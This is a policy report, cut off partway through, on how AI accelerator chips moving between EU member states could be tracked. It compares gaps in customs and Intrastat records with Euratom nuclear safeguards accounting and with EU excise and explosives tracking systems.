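# Tracking AI chip transfers within the EU single market

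## What the EU records when an AI chip crosses a border

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Almost every accelerator in the European Union comes from outside it. An imported chip passes through customs once, on entry, and its owner can then move it between the 27 member states without a customs declaration. Tax offices and statistical agencies collect information on trade between member states, but it doesn't show where a particular chip is. An EU register of which accelerators exist, who holds them and where would fill that gap, but there isn't one. The nearest working model is for nuclear material. European inspectors have kept accounts of uranium and plutonium that cross the same internal borders for more than sixty years.

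### The hardware

Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were originally meant for 3-D graphics. Google designs its own type, the tensor processing unit. According to the European Union's *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), a paper for the OECD's competition committee, Nvidia, AMD, Intel and others sell the chips, and equipment makers or the buyers themselves build them into machines.

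An accelerator can cross a border as a part on its own circuit board, inside a server, or inside a rack, which is a finished cabinet of servers and cabling. A common server design holds eight accelerators, and one Nvidia rack design holds 72 GPUs. Trade records count the item on the invoice, so one recorded item may be a single board or a whole rack.

A large European site holds tens of thousands of accelerators. The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) gives up to 25,000 advanced processors for the best-equipped AI Factories, the EU's publicly funded AI supercomputing centres. There were 19 AI Factories, planned or running, in 16 member states by late 2025. The most powerful, JUPITER in Germany, has the capacity of about 24,000 H100s, according to the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's *Tender Specifications* (2026). (The H100 is an Nvidia GPU that serves as a common yardstick,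 and the Joint Undertaking is the body through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers.)

That tender is for much larger sites, which the EU calls AI Gigafactories. Four would grow to at least 75,000 H100-equivalents each and three to at least 100,000, for a total of at least 600,000 if all seven go ahead. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (2026) expects to place them in at least seven member states. These figures measure performance, and the specifications ask for the newest hardware. Newer chips each do the work of more than one H100, so a register that counts physical chips would probably show fewer than 600,000.

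One gigafactory may also span several countries. The specifications give the example of 75,000 chips at a site in one member state and 50,000 at a site in another, under single management. Such an operator could move servers across a border without selling them.

### Borders for goods and borders for people

The customs union and the single market govern the movement of goods, including chips. The Schengen area doesn't affect whether anyone records a chip crossing a border, because its rules are about the movement of people.

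Within the customs union, member states charge the same duties on goods from outside and none on goods from each other. The single market removes other obstacles to trade between them, including, since 1993, customs paperwork at internal borders. Schengen countries have ended routine passport checks at the borders they share.

The Schengen area, which removes routine passport checks, and the EU's customs union, which removes customs declarations, cover different countries. Ireland is in the EU but outside Schengen, so a driver who takes a server from France to Ireland by ferry shows a passport but files no customs declaration. Switzerland is in Schengen but outside the customs union, so the driver can usually enter without a passport check but must declare the server. Schengen states sometimes bring back border checks for a limited period, and a lorry going from Germany to Poland may then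 have to stop. The police check people and keep no record of the cargo.

### Into the EU at Rotterdam

Suppose a Polish data-centre company buys a server with eight accelerators from a manufacturer in Taiwan, and the server arrives at Rotterdam. Poland is a realistic destination because it is among the countries that will host AI Factories, according to PISM, a foreign-policy institute in Warsaw.

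The company or its agent files a declaration for "release for free circulation", the procedure that turns foreign goods into EU goods. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/234* (2021) sets out the data that declarations may contain. These include the parties, the value of the goods and the taxes due, the places and countries involved, the means of transport, the identity of the goods and references to any licences. The declarant gives a quantity in a unit such as pieces only where the EU's tariff database requires one.

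EU records identify goods mostly by commodity code, which denotes a class of product. Heading 8471, for data-processing machines, covers laptops and ordinary web servers as well as servers full of accelerators. Where the code requires a number of pieces, each machine counts as one piece, even if it is a server containing eight accelerators.

The declaration may well list Poland as the destination. The Dutch statistical office generally takes its data on imports from outside the EU from customs declarations, and its *Manual Statistics Declaration International Trade in Goods* (CBS, 2026) includes a field for the member state for which imported goods are ultimately destined. But the entry records only what the importer expected on the day of clearance. Nobody in Poland confirms to Dutch customs that the server arrived, and if the company sells it to a Czech firm a week later, the entry still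 lists Poland. If a firm in another member state stores or processes the goods on the way, the declarant is instructed to name that state instead, so a server that spends a month with a German integrator would be recorded as destined for Germany.

The importer could also send the server on to Poland under a customs transit procedure and clear it there. Polish customs would then hold the import declaration. In both cases, the customs records end when the server is released.

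### On the road to Poland

From Rotterdam onwards the server leaves traces in private papers, VAT returns and trade statistics.

The private papers are often the most detailed of these. An invoice or packing list may include the serial number of every machine, and the haulier's consignment note lists the sender, the recipient and the place of delivery. The companies keep these papers in their own files. A tax inspector can ask to see them in an audit but has to know which company to ask, and someone looking for a missing chip does not know that.

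A company that sells goods to a business in another member state reports the sale to its own tax office for VAT purposes, under the customer's VAT number. The report gives the value of the sale but not the type of goods. CBS, the Dutch statistics office, receives this information from the Dutch tax authority every month, but still has to send companies a separate questionnaire because EU law requires statistics by type of goods.

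VAT records can also point to the wrong country. The CBS manual describes a Dutch company that sells goods to a German customer, who has already resold them to a buyer in Sweden. The goods go straight from the Netherlands to Sweden, and the invoice goes to Germany. Under a simplified scheme for such chains, the Dutch company's VAT listing carries the German customer's number. If the goods were AI accelerators, the listing would identify a firm that never physically received them.

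### What the trade statistics leave out

The trade statistics come closest to recording the movement itself. The Polish finance ministry's *General information on INTRASTAT* describes Intrastat as the system for statistics on trade between member states that no customs declaration covers. Companies file a declaration each month. The CBS manual gives an example much like the Rotterdam server, in which a French company buys goods in China, has them flown to Schiphol, clears them through customs there and trucks them to France. The company must use the same transaction code in both the customs declaration and the statistical declaration for the leg from the Netherlands to France.

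If the Polish company did the same, the Dutch statistics would show that it had moved a data-processing machine of a certain value to Poland in a certain month. That record would be useful, but it will often be missing, and it contains little information when it exists.

Many companies never have to file Intrastat declarations. According to VATupdate's *Intrastat the Netherlands update on 2023 reporting obligations* (2023), the Netherlands replaced fixed reporting thresholds in January 2023 with a monthly sample, and CBS notifies the companies it picks. The aim is to observe 95% of the value of trade directly, and the smaller traders that make up the rest file nothing. Poland has kept thresholds, which Meridian Global Services' *Intrastat Threshold for 2026 period in Poland* lists as 6 million zloty a year for arrivals and 2.8 million for dispatches. If, for illustration, a server with eight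 accelerators cost 1 million zloty, a company in Poland with no other purchases from the EU could receive five servers (forty accelerators) in a year without having to file an arrivals declaration.

A company also risks little by not reporting. The maximum fine in Poland is 3,000 zloty for each month and type of transaction, according to Piekłowski (2026), *The President of the Central Statistical Office has approved the statistical thresholds*. That is 0.3% of the value of one server at the same assumed price.

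When a company does file, the declaration contains an eight-digit commodity code, a weight or number of items, a value, the partner's VAT number and the country. It has no field for a serial number, only an optional reference field for the company's own bookkeeping. The manual encourages companies with very large files to merge entries, so 800 identical machines from one country can go into a single record. Merging loses no statistical information, but the resulting record is of little use for identifying the individual machines.

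Moves within one company are even harder to see. If the Polish company sends the server from a site in Poznań to one in Kraków, Intrastat does not apply, because the server has not crossed a border. If it sends the server to its own site in Germany, the transfer is reportable in principle, and the Dutch manual has transaction codes for transfers of a company's own goods. But companies report by VAT number, and in the Netherlands a company combines the trade of all business units under that number, so the declaration would not show which building a machine left. A gigafactory with sites in two member states would face this problem during routine maintenance and upgrades.

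Estonia's recent practice shows how much the needs of statistics differ from those of a register. According to Statistics Estonia's *Main changes in Intrastat 2025*, the country stopped asking companies about arrivals in 2025, after three years of analysis found the data on goods received from other countries good enough for its import statistics. This makes sense for producing a reliable national total. But when only the sender reports a shipment, nobody can check that report against the receiver's, so a server that left one country and never reached the other looks the same in the data as one that arrived.

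### Who would want a better record

Export control is the most immediate reason to track chips within the EU. An exporter needs a licence to send certain advanced technology out of the EU, and if a chip leaves without one, its absence is harder to notice after it has passed through several member states and owners. Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026) reported that on 30 November 2026 the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, defended the bloc's export controls as effective and said there was "no leakage". He was responding to a US bill that could harm ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking equipment, so accelerators were not the main issue. If a commissioner made the same claim about accelerators, the EU would have no records to support it at present.

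Supplier countries have their own interest in where the chips go. A US rule of January 2025, since withdrawn, even treated some member states differently from others. European governments may prefer an EU-run record to checks by an outside power. They have already raised concerns about how Washington's plan to expand Pax Silica, its AI supply-chain alliance, would affect their regulatory autonomy, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026).

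A second, more speculative reason is that governments might one day agree to limit the computing power available for AI. No such treaty exists, but its parties would need to know how many accelerators each had at the start and whether that number had changed. The EU could not answer either question today.

The EU's current chip legislation has goals other than tracking chips. European Parliament Research's *Chips act 2.0* (2026) describes the aims of the Commission's June proposal as more demand for chips, support for their design and production in the EU, and simpler rules. The proposal itself, the European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), starts from the EU's almost complete dependence on the United States and Asia for the most advanced chips, including AI chips. It would support a platform on which companies share aggregated supply-chain information, without commercially sensitive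 details, so that the Commission can see shortages coming. A list of who holds which accelerators would not be aggregated, and for most holders it would contain commercial secrets. As of early December 2026, no published design for an EU register of accelerators had come to light. Any account of how one might work, including the one in the following sections, is an illustration put together from parts that already operate elsewhere.

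### The nuclear model

Most of those parts come from nuclear safeguards, the measures used to check that nobody diverts nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons. The operator of a plant keeps a running account of its uranium or plutonium and reports the changes. Inspectors visit to compare the account with the material, and use seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. Safeguards are meant to detect a diversion early enough for other governments to react, but they cannot physically stop one.

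The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in Vienna in 1957, applies safeguards around the world. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons agree to accept its safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The agency publishes its conclusions every year.

The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, was founded by a 1957 treaty. It is legally separate from the EU but has the same members and institutions, and the treaty gives the European Commission its own nuclear inspectors. Operators report directly to the Commission, including when they send nuclear material to another member state. The Commission can therefore track a shipment of uranium from the Netherlands to Germany in one set of accounts, even though customs officers don't check it at the border.

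## How Euratom follows nuclear material between member states

When uranium crosses an internal border, the plant that sends it reports a shipment and the plant that receives it reports a receipt. The Commission can follow the uranium by checking one report against the other.

Euratom's system for tracking nuclear material was set up partly because the United States, the world's largest supplier of nuclear material in the 1950s, wanted its exports to stay in civilian use and remain traceable. Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a legal officer at the European Commission, recounts this in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026). The system was also meant to keep Germany from developing nuclear weapons.

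*Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025) sets out the current rules and binds operators directly in every member state.

### Who reports, and for what

The operator, meaning whoever is legally responsible for a nuclear installation, must report regardless of who owns the uranium. If a company outside the EU controls the plant, the local management must meet the obligations. Very little is fully exempt from the rules, and the main exception is for finished products from which the material cannot practically be recovered. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation 2006/40/Euratom* (2005), a set of guidelines for operators, gives ceramic glaze and gas mantles as examples.

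Operators must tell their national authorities what they send to the Commission, but those authorities don't normally collect the figures or pass them on, though they can do so for groups of very small holders. According to Mildenstein, safeguards are no longer a matter of national sovereignty because the member states have transferred this field to the Community.

The operator of a new plant must describe the installation to the Commission at least 200 days before the first nuclear material is due to arrive. After consulting the operator and the member state, the Commission issues a decision specific to that plant on how it will keep its nuclear material accounts. The most important item in the decision is the list of material balance areas.

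A material balance area is a plant, or part of a plant, for which the operator can determine how much nuclear material enters or leaves in each transfer and how much is present when stock is taken. A small reactor might be a single area. A fuel factory might have one for its store of uranium powder and another for its production line. Each area has a four-character code and its own account.

The boundaries of the areas determine what counts as a transfer. Moving a drum between shelves within an area doesn't change the account, although the operator should update its own list of locations. If the drum moves to another area, both areas must report it, even if they are next door to each other. The entry has the same code whether the drum goes to the next building or to another member state. Euratom's accounts track material from site to site, mostly regardless of national borders inside the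 EU, whereas trade statistics leave out moves within a country.

### The monthly report and the yearly count

For each area, the operator sends the Commission an inventory change report within 15 days of the end of the month. The report lists every gain and loss. If nothing has changed, the operator still has to send a report and carry over the previous balance. The reports have consecutive numbers, so the Commission can see if one is missing.

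These reports keep the "book inventory" up to date, which is the amount that should be in the area according to the records:

book inventory = last physical inventory + gains − losses

At some point the operator has to check this figure against the material itself. It must take a physical inventory every calendar year, with no more than 14 months between one and the next, and report the result within 30 days. The Commission also wants the plan for the count at least 40 days in advance so that it can schedule its own work. The operator then calculates the "material unaccounted for":

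material unaccounted for = physical inventory − book inventory

Suppose a factory had 10,000 kg of uranium at its last count, has since received 4,000 kg and has shipped 3,500 kg. Its book inventory is 10,500 kg. If it now measures 10,497 kg, the material unaccounted for is −3 kg. The cause could be theft, measurement error or powder stuck in a pipe. The operator reports the 3 kg and adjusts the book inventory so that the next year starts from the measured amount.

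The timing of the reports has also caused problems. The European Commission's guidelines describe cases in which the IAEA received the results of a physical inventory before the monthly report for the same period. The IAEA's system then issued error warnings, because the account did not balance without the changes in the monthly report. Operators now split the report for a month in which they count their material. If an operator counts its material on 10 June, it sends one report for the changes up to 10 June and another for the rest of the month, and the first has to arrive no later than the results of the count.

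A laboratory that holds very little nuclear material can qualify for simpler reporting rules. The limits are, for example, 5 g of plutonium or 1 kg of low-enriched uranium. (A laboratory with several materials adds up the percentage of each limit it uses, so 4 g of plutonium takes up 80% of its allowance.) It can then report once a year as long as its holdings don't change. If it sends material to another site or receives some, the normal deadline of 15 days after the end of the month applies again, so Euratom still learns of transfers promptly.

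### From a Swedish factory to a Finnish reactor

Suppose a factory in Sweden sends 40 fuel assemblies to a reactor in Finland. A fuel assembly is a bundle of metal rods filled with uranium. It is probably the closest nuclear counterpart to a server, because it is a solid object that operators can identify and count. The assemblies leave on 28 March and arrive on 2 April.

If the operators treat each assembly as a separate batch, the main entries for one assembly might look like this. The area codes, batch name and weights are invented.

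| Entry | Factory's report | Reactor's report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting area | SE01 | FI02 |
| Type of change | SD (shipment within the EU) | RD (receipt from within the EU) |
| Other area | FI02 | SE01 |
| Batch name | FA0117 | FA0117 |
| Number of items | 1 | 1 |
| Weight of uranium | 180,000 g | 180,000 g |
| Weight of uranium-235 | 7,200 g | 7,200 g |
| Date of change | 28 March | 2 April |
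| Report due | 15 April | 15 May |

The lines also list the material's form and a code for any conditions that a supplier country has attached to it.

The Commission matches the sender's report with the receiver's mainly by area codes and batch name. Each side reports the other's area code. The sender chooses the batch name, and the receiver must report the same name even if it uses a different naming system internally. An operator can't reuse a name for another batch in the same area. If the Commission looks for a receipt from SE01 with the name FA0117, it should therefore find one line, in the account of FI02.

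The batch name matters all the more because each operator numbers its own transactions, and the two reports don't have to share a shipment number. The receiver can't guess the batch names, so European Commission rules require the sender to provide all the information the receiver needs for its report.

If the reactor operator later renames the batch, it reports a "rebatching" with both the old name and the new one. Someone tracking the assembly can then match the Swedish name to the Finnish one without asking either company.

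Corrections also stay on record. To correct a wrong weight, an operator must send a line that deletes the wrong entry and another that adds the right one, with references to the original report and line, instead of sending a new version of the report. Each line has a check code calculated from its contents, and a deletion can cite the check code of the line it cancels. The operator adds a forgotten entry as a line labelled "late". The Commission can therefore see both the current balance and how often an operator has corrected its reports.

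### How long a missing shipment can go unnoticed

The Swedish factory reports the shipment by 15 April. The reactor received the fuel in April, so it has until 15 May to report the receipt. For up to a month, the Commission may have a report of the shipment but not of the receipt, even though nothing is wrong. If the fuel had disappeared on the road on 29 March, the accounts alone might not show it until the middle of May, almost seven weeks after it left.

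However, operators must send the Commission a special report as soon as they become aware of a possible loss, including one on the way to or from the plant. A separate rule covers considerable delays, but it applies to operators who have had to give advance notice of a transfer. Shipments from Sweden to Finland don't normally need that notice, so a delay alone usually wouldn't have to be reported. The factory and the reactor would presumably phone each other long before the middle of May, because fuel is expensive and the reactor needs it. The Commission relies on that commercial interest more than the deadlines suggest.

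An operator could also report a receipt that never took place. The two companies' lines would match, so it would take a count to detect the false record. The entry would add 180 kg of uranium to the reactor's book inventory, and the next honest count would come up 180 kg short. That count could be more than a year away, unless inspectors looked first.

### When the two reports don't agree

The weights in the table are identical because the reactor's operator has no practical way to weigh the uranium inside a finished assembly. The operator copies the factory's figure and adds a code showing that the uranium was measured in another area.

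With loose material, the sender's and receiver's measurements can differ. Suppose a conversion plant sends a cylinder that it measures as containing 2,000 kg of uranium, and the factory that receives it measures 1,999 kg. This gap between the two figures is called a "shipper/receiver difference" and has its own code, DI. The receiver can enter a receipt of 2,000 kg, which matches the sender's report, and a difference of −1 kg on a separate line. This corrects the balance and keeps the disagreement visible. If the receiver entered just 1,999 kg, the two reports wouldn't match, and if it entered just 2,000 kg, the error would turn up later as material unaccounted for, when it would be much harder to trace to one cylinder.

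A difference of one kilogram probably means very little, because two sets of scales rarely agree exactly. But if the same sender's cylinders were always a kilogram short, it would be worth finding out why.

An operator that doesn't know the other side's area code enters "F" if the other area is in France or "W" if it is in a member state without nuclear weapons, and writes the full name and address in the comment field. "W" only narrows the search to 26 countries, so the comment is needed to identify the receiver. Addresses are harder for a computer to match than codes because they may be abbreviated, misspelled or in another language, so a person probably needs to check some of these entries.

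Operators can also sometimes combine very small transfers into one entry. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of an operator who sends a sample of a few grams to a laboratory every day. If the decision for the plant allows it, the operator can report one shipment of 30 items at the end of the month, with a comment, instead of 30 shipments of one item. This is sensible for samples, but the Dutch trade statistics allow similar grouping for 800 identical machines, where the loss of detail is much greater.

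### Carriers and brokers

Carriers transport the fuel from the factory to the reactor. They don't file monthly reports and have no material balance area, but they must obtain a receipt every time the material changes hands.

The rule also covers companies that store material briefly during transport. They may accept or hand over nuclear material only against a signed and dated receipt that names both parties and describes the material and its quantity. For security reasons, the receipt may give just an identification number for the consignment, as long as the sender and receiver have records showing what the number refers to. They must keep these records for at least five years. If a carrier's ordinary transport papers already contain all the information, those papers are enough.

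If a shipment went missing, an inspector could follow the receipts to the last company that signed for it. The receipts are less useful for discovering that a shipment is missing, since nobody sends them to the Commission. The haulier's consignment note for a server contains some of the same information, but a register official would have no comparable right to expect a signature at each handover.

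Brokers don't handle the material, so they don't appear in the accounts as senders or receivers. They still have to record each deal, including the parties, the date, the quantity and type of material, and its origin and destination, and keep those records for at least five years after the contract expires.

Treating brokers and holders separately avoids the problem with VAT records, which can point to a firm that never had the goods. If a German broker arranged a sale of uranium from a Dutch plant to a Swedish one, the Dutch plant would name the Swedish plant as the receiver, and the broker would keep a file to provide on request.

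### When the Commission wants to know in advance

The monthly reports describe transfers that have already happened. Operators must also notify the Commission before exporting nuclear material from the EU, importing it into the EU, or shipping it in either direction between France and another member state. Shipments between two of the other 26 member states generally don't require advance notice.

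France, the only member state with nuclear weapons, has a separate agreement with the IAEA, so material that crosses the French border moves from one agreement to another. France can also assign material to its defence programme, where the regulation no longer applies. The accounts have one code for civil material that enters the programme and another for material that comes back.

The Commission has a more basic reason to want notice of exports. Reactor operators in Sweden and Finland report to the Commission, but those in Japan do not, so it can't match a shipment to Japan with a receipt in its own accounts.

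Advance notice is only necessary for larger amounts, above one "effective kilogram". This unit gives more weight to material that is closer to being usable in a weapon. For plutonium, it is simply the weight in kilograms. For uranium with at least 1% of the fissile isotopes uranium-235 or uranium-233, it is the weight multiplied by the square of that share:

effective kilograms = weight in kg × (enrichment)²

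Less enriched uranium has a fixed multiplier of 0.0001 if its enrichment is above 0.5%, and 0.00005 if it is 0.5% or lower. The amount of material that makes up one effective kilogram therefore varies widely.

| Material | Weight equal to one effective kilogram |
| --- | --- |
| Plutonium | 1 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 90% | about 1.2 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 4% | 625 kg |
| Natural uranium (about 0.7%) | 10,000 kg |
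| Uranium depleted to 0.5% or less | 20,000 kg |

The 40 assemblies in the example contain 7,200 kg of uranium enriched to 4%, or about 11.5 effective kilograms. The Swedish factory would need to give notice if it sent them to France or the United States, but not if it sent them to Finland.

The limit also applies to the total that an installation sends to the same country in any 12 months, so an operator can't avoid the rule by dividing a large order into small consignments. The notice must reach the Commission at least eight working days before the operator packs the material. The receiver must also give notice, by the date of arrival at the latest and at least five working days before it unpacks. These notice periods give an inspector time to examine the material, and perhaps seal the container, while the material is still accessible. If a supplier country has to agree to the transfer,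 the operator must wait until the Commission confirms that the country has agreed.

The Commission can change these conditions for a particular plant, because Article 8(3)(b) of the regulation allows its decision for that plant to specify when shipments and receipts need advance notice. It could presumably use this to require notice of shipments from Sweden to Finland without imposing the same duty on every operator in the EU.

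### The new forms arrive in 2028

The regulation took effect on 6 July 2025. According to a notice from the European Commission (2025), its aims include reducing the work for users of small amounts of nuclear material and increasing electronic reporting. The new report formats apply only from 16 October 2028. Until then, operators use the formats in the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) No 302/2005 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2005), which the new regulation has otherwise replaced. The reporting deadlines described above already apply, but the codes and fields in the Swedish example follow the new format.

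Operators have more than three years to prepare for a new version of a report they already send every month. Companies that have never reported their accelerators would probably also need a long transition period.

### How well the accounts work

The European Commission finished evaluating the 2005 rules in 2022. Its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2023)793* (2023) reports that operators and authorities had implemented the rules successfully, but that the rules had gradually become less effective, mostly because the nuclear industry and its technology had changed. For example, they did not properly cover underground waste repositories or the dismantling of old plants.

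The evaluation drew on replies from 85 operators and 23 national authorities across 26 member states, and their views generally matched the Commission's. This agreement is some evidence that the reporting is workable. It is weaker evidence that the accounts would detect theft, because the operators are the ones under supervision and the Commission was assessing its own system. The memorandum describes the benefits as significant but intangible, since the aim is to prevent unlikely events with very serious consequences. If no uranium goes missing, it is hard to know how much the accounts contributed.

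To back up the accounts, the Commission may inspect installations with or without notice. The European Union's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) also lets the Commission impose sanctions on operators, ranging from a warning to taking the material away.

The Commission does use these powers. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency reports 82 inspections in 2020 and 62 in 2021 that were unannounced or came with no more than 48 hours' notice. Most inspections are planned with the operator, partly because it is technically difficult to divert material from many installations, such as power reactors. The most useful figures for anyone designing a register of chips would be how many shipments lack a matching receipt at any one time and how long it takes to resolve them, but the inspection counts don't cover either.

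Formal sanctions are rare. Mildenstein lists eight between 1990 and 2006. Seven were warnings to operators in Britain, France and Spain. In the other case, the Commission placed a German fuel company under administration in 1990.

In 2021, the European Commission issued another warning, to a nuclear research centre in Portugal that belongs to the Instituto Superior Técnico. According to the published summary of *Commission Decision (Euratom) 2021/1802* (2021), the centre had failed to send a correct and complete technical description of its installation on time, and to set up and maintain a reliable accounting system that could report its complete inventory. The Commission gave it three months to report on what it had done to fix these failures. The summary doesn't mention any theft or diversion.

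The Portuguese case concerns a weakness that matching can't fix. If a holder doesn't know what it has, its monthly reports may be wrong even when they are on time and correctly formatted. Matching can't detect old material that was never recorded, because there is no shipment to match. The holder in this case was a specialist nuclear centre with a legal duty to keep accounts, and inspectors could visit at any time. An ordinary company with a few racks of accelerators would have less experience of this kind of bookkeeping, and quite possibly less interest in it.

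### What doesn't carry over to chips

Nuclear material is kept in relatively few places, and the authorities know about most of them long before the material arrives. A reactor operator needs a licence, construction takes years, and the Commission has the technical details at least 200 days before the first delivery. By contrast, a company can buy a server with eight accelerators and install it in an existing building within days, and it needs no licence to own it. An AI gigafactory is as conspicuous as a nuclear plant, and the Commission could probably deal with its operator in much the same way, but it would have no list of the thousands of smaller firms, universities and hosting companies that might have a few accelerators each.

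The accounts also measure nuclear material by weight. Uranium can be a gas, a powder or a metal, and operators routinely mix and divide it, so batches can't be told apart once they are in the same tank. The system therefore has to tolerate small differences between recorded and measured weights, and it has special entries for them. Chips can be counted, so if the records list 800 and someone counts 799, either a chip is missing or the records are wrong. But a count wouldn't reveal that someone had replaced a new accelerator with an old one. A register would have to follow individual devices, which is closer to how Euratom tracks fuel assemblies than to how it tracks powder.

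Late detection also matters more for AI accelerators than for reactor fuel. Fuel enriched to 4% can't be used in a bomb unless a thief has an enrichment plant to process it further, so a delay of several weeks before a loss shows up in the accounts is less alarming. A stolen accelerator can be used immediately, and within seven weeks it could be on another continent and have been used for seven weeks of computing.

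Finally, as Mildenstein explains, Article 86 of the Euratom Treaty makes the Community the nominal owner of all fissile material that companies produce in the EU or import. Under Article 87, the companies have possession of the material and an unlimited right to use it. The EU's top court has relied on this arrangement to reason that any loss or misuse of the material necessarily concerns the Community, because the Community owns it. Nothing similar exists for chips, which belong to the companies that buy them, and a proposal to transfer ownership of 600,000 accelerators to the EU, even nominally, would have little chance of being adopted.

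Ownership may matter less than it seems, though. Euratom's reporting rules also cover natural uranium and thorium, which the treaty classes as source materials rather than fissile ones. The regulation's legal basis is the articles that require the Commission to ensure that nobody diverts nuclear material and to make operators keep records, not Article 86, which covers ownership of fissile materials. The Commission can demand accounts from a uranium plant because the treaty gives it that power. If the EU had a comparable legal power over data centres, it could demand accounts of their chips without owning them.

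## How the EU follows other controlled goods, and on what legal basis

The EU already tracks several other kinds of goods across its internal borders without stopping lorries at them. Tax offices track alcohol, tobacco and fuel. Other authorities control explosives, radioactive sources and "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The EU passed laws on all of these goods under its treaties, and some of the same treaty articles could support a law on AI chips.

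| Goods | Before dispatch | What travels with the goods | Who confirms receipt | If nobody confirms | Who holds the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alcohol, tobacco, fuel | Sender files an electronic document | A reference code | Receiver, within five working days | Tax falls due after four months | National systems, linked by the Commission |
| Explosives | Receiver gets approval from its own state | Approval document, unique marking | Nobody | Nothing automatic | Companies and national authorities |
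| Sealed radioactive sources | Receiver gets a declaration stamped | Ordinary transport papers | Nobody; sender reports every quarter | Nothing automatic | Authority in the receiving state |
| Dual-use items | Sender gets a licence, for a short list of items | A note on the commercial documents | Nobody | Nothing automatic | Companies and national licensing offices |

### Alcohol, tobacco and fuel

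Excise duty is a tax on the consumption of particular goods. A producer can send such goods to another member state before anyone has paid the tax, and if they disappear on the way, a government loses the revenue. *Council Directive (EU) 2020/262* sets the rules, and companies and authorities exchange the documents through the Excise Movement and Control System (EMCS).

Suppose a distillery in Poland sends untaxed vodka to a warehouse in Spain. Before the lorry leaves, the distillery submits a draft electronic document to the Polish authorities. If the data are valid, the authorities give the document a unique reference code and send the document to the Spanish authorities, who forward it to the warehouse. The driver carries the code and must give it to any official who asks. When the vodka arrives, the warehouse has five working days to report the receipt. The Spanish authorities check the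 report and send a confirmation to the Polish authorities, who forward it to the distillery.

Euratom has to match two separate reports. In EMCS, the sender opens a record and the receiver closes the same one, so nobody has to search for a batch name. Any record still open after the expected arrival date is a warning.

EMCS links more than 80,000 traders with 27 national administrations, according to the British government's guidance on *Movements between Northern Ireland and EU countries*. Each member state has built its own application to a common design, and the European Commission maintains the central domain that connects them. The Commission's list of EMCS rules includes a separate EU law on a register of the traders and tax warehouses.

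If the warehouse never reports the vodka's arrival, and nobody shows within four months that it arrived or where it went missing, the law presumes that it went missing in Poland on the day the lorry left, and the tax is due there. The distillery must provide a guarantee for this risk, unless the authorities let the haulier, the owner or the receiver provide it instead. A guarantor who didn't know that the vodka had failed to arrive gets another month to find evidence. If it emerges within three years of dispatch that the vodka disappeared in France, France collects the tax and Poland refunds what it collected.

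The presumption is useful because somebody owes the tax even if no official has found out what happened to the vodka. A chip register could copy it by treating an accelerator as missing until the sender or receiver shows where it is. The guarantee would be harder to copy, because the unpaid tax on a lorry of vodka is a known sum, but an accelerator crossing an internal border carries no suspended tax. Legislators would have to choose a fine or deposit instead. They would also want a much shorter period than four months.

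EMCS can handle some exceptions to the usual procedure. A sender can change the destination while goods are in transit, which would help if a server were resold on the way. If the system is down, the goods can travel with a paper document, and the sender enters the data later. Since 2023, electronic documents have also covered goods that were taxed in one member state and then moved to another for commercial purposes. Companies must register before they send or receive such goods, but those that do so only occasionally can get a certificate for a fixed quantity, a single trading partner and a limited period. A similar certificate could work for a firm that buys one server every three years.

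Member states can also exempt small wine producers (those making less than 1,000 hectolitres a year) from many of the rules, according to a summary on EUR-Lex.

### The tobacco that EMCS never sees

The amount of fraud EMCS prevents is hard to estimate. The closest recent audit is the European Court of Auditors' *Combating the illicit trade in tobacco in the EU* (2026), which examined the fight against illicit tobacco as a whole. It cites a Commission estimate that the illicit trade costs the EU and its member states €13 billion a year, and another that illicit products made up 8.8% of cigarette consumption in 2023.

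The auditors treat the €13 billion figure with caution because it comes from external studies, and they found no reliable estimate of the market's size. Only four member states told them they had official data for such an estimate. Others relied on industry-funded studies, such as an annual report commissioned by a tobacco manufacturer.

Much illicit tobacco never enters EMCS, so these losses don't measure how often the system fails. Smugglers bring cigarettes in from outside the EU, and the authorities have found illegal factories in almost all member states. A second system tracks tobacco through a code on every legal packet, but it doesn't cover raw tobacco or cigarette-making machines. Illegal factories can therefore get both from suppliers who have no duty under EU law to trace these goods.

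Accelerators are easier in this respect because nobody can make one in a rented warehouse. Almost all are imported, so a register could start from customs records, though it might miss smuggled chips and those already in the EU before it began.

The auditors also sampled ten seizures in each of four countries and checked whether the authorities had shared information with another member state. They found cooperation in 14 of the 40 cases, with between two and five in each country. Some of the other seizures may not have involved another country. But customs officers complained that information was incomplete and late, and some were unsure which of several communication systems the law required them to use. A Czech inspector who found an unregistered accelerator would need one obvious place to report it.

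### Explosives

The European Union's *Directive 2014/28/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) sets the rules for civil explosives, such as those used in quarries and mines. Under its *Security provisions*, the receiver must first get approval from the authority in its own member state, which checks that the receiver may legally acquire explosives and has the necessary licences. The company responsible for the transfer must also notify every member state on the route and get its approval.

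The authority then issues a document that stays with the explosives until they reach their destination. If it wants tighter supervision, it can ask in advance for details such as the route and the expected departure and arrival dates. For less sensitive transfers, it can approve shipments for a fixed period.

The receiver of explosives keeps a copy of the document and must show it on request. Unlike a receiver of excise goods, it doesn't have to tell the authorities that the shipment arrived, and the explosives aren't presumed lost if no confirmation comes by a set deadline.

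The EU instead relies on marking to identify and trace explosives. A 2008 directive requires manufacturers and importers to put a unique code on each item or, for some small products, on the smallest package. The scannable code identifies the country, production site and product. Every company in the supply chain must record the codes it handles and know where each explosive is while it has custody. It must keep these records for ten years and give the authorities a contact who can answer questions outside office hours.

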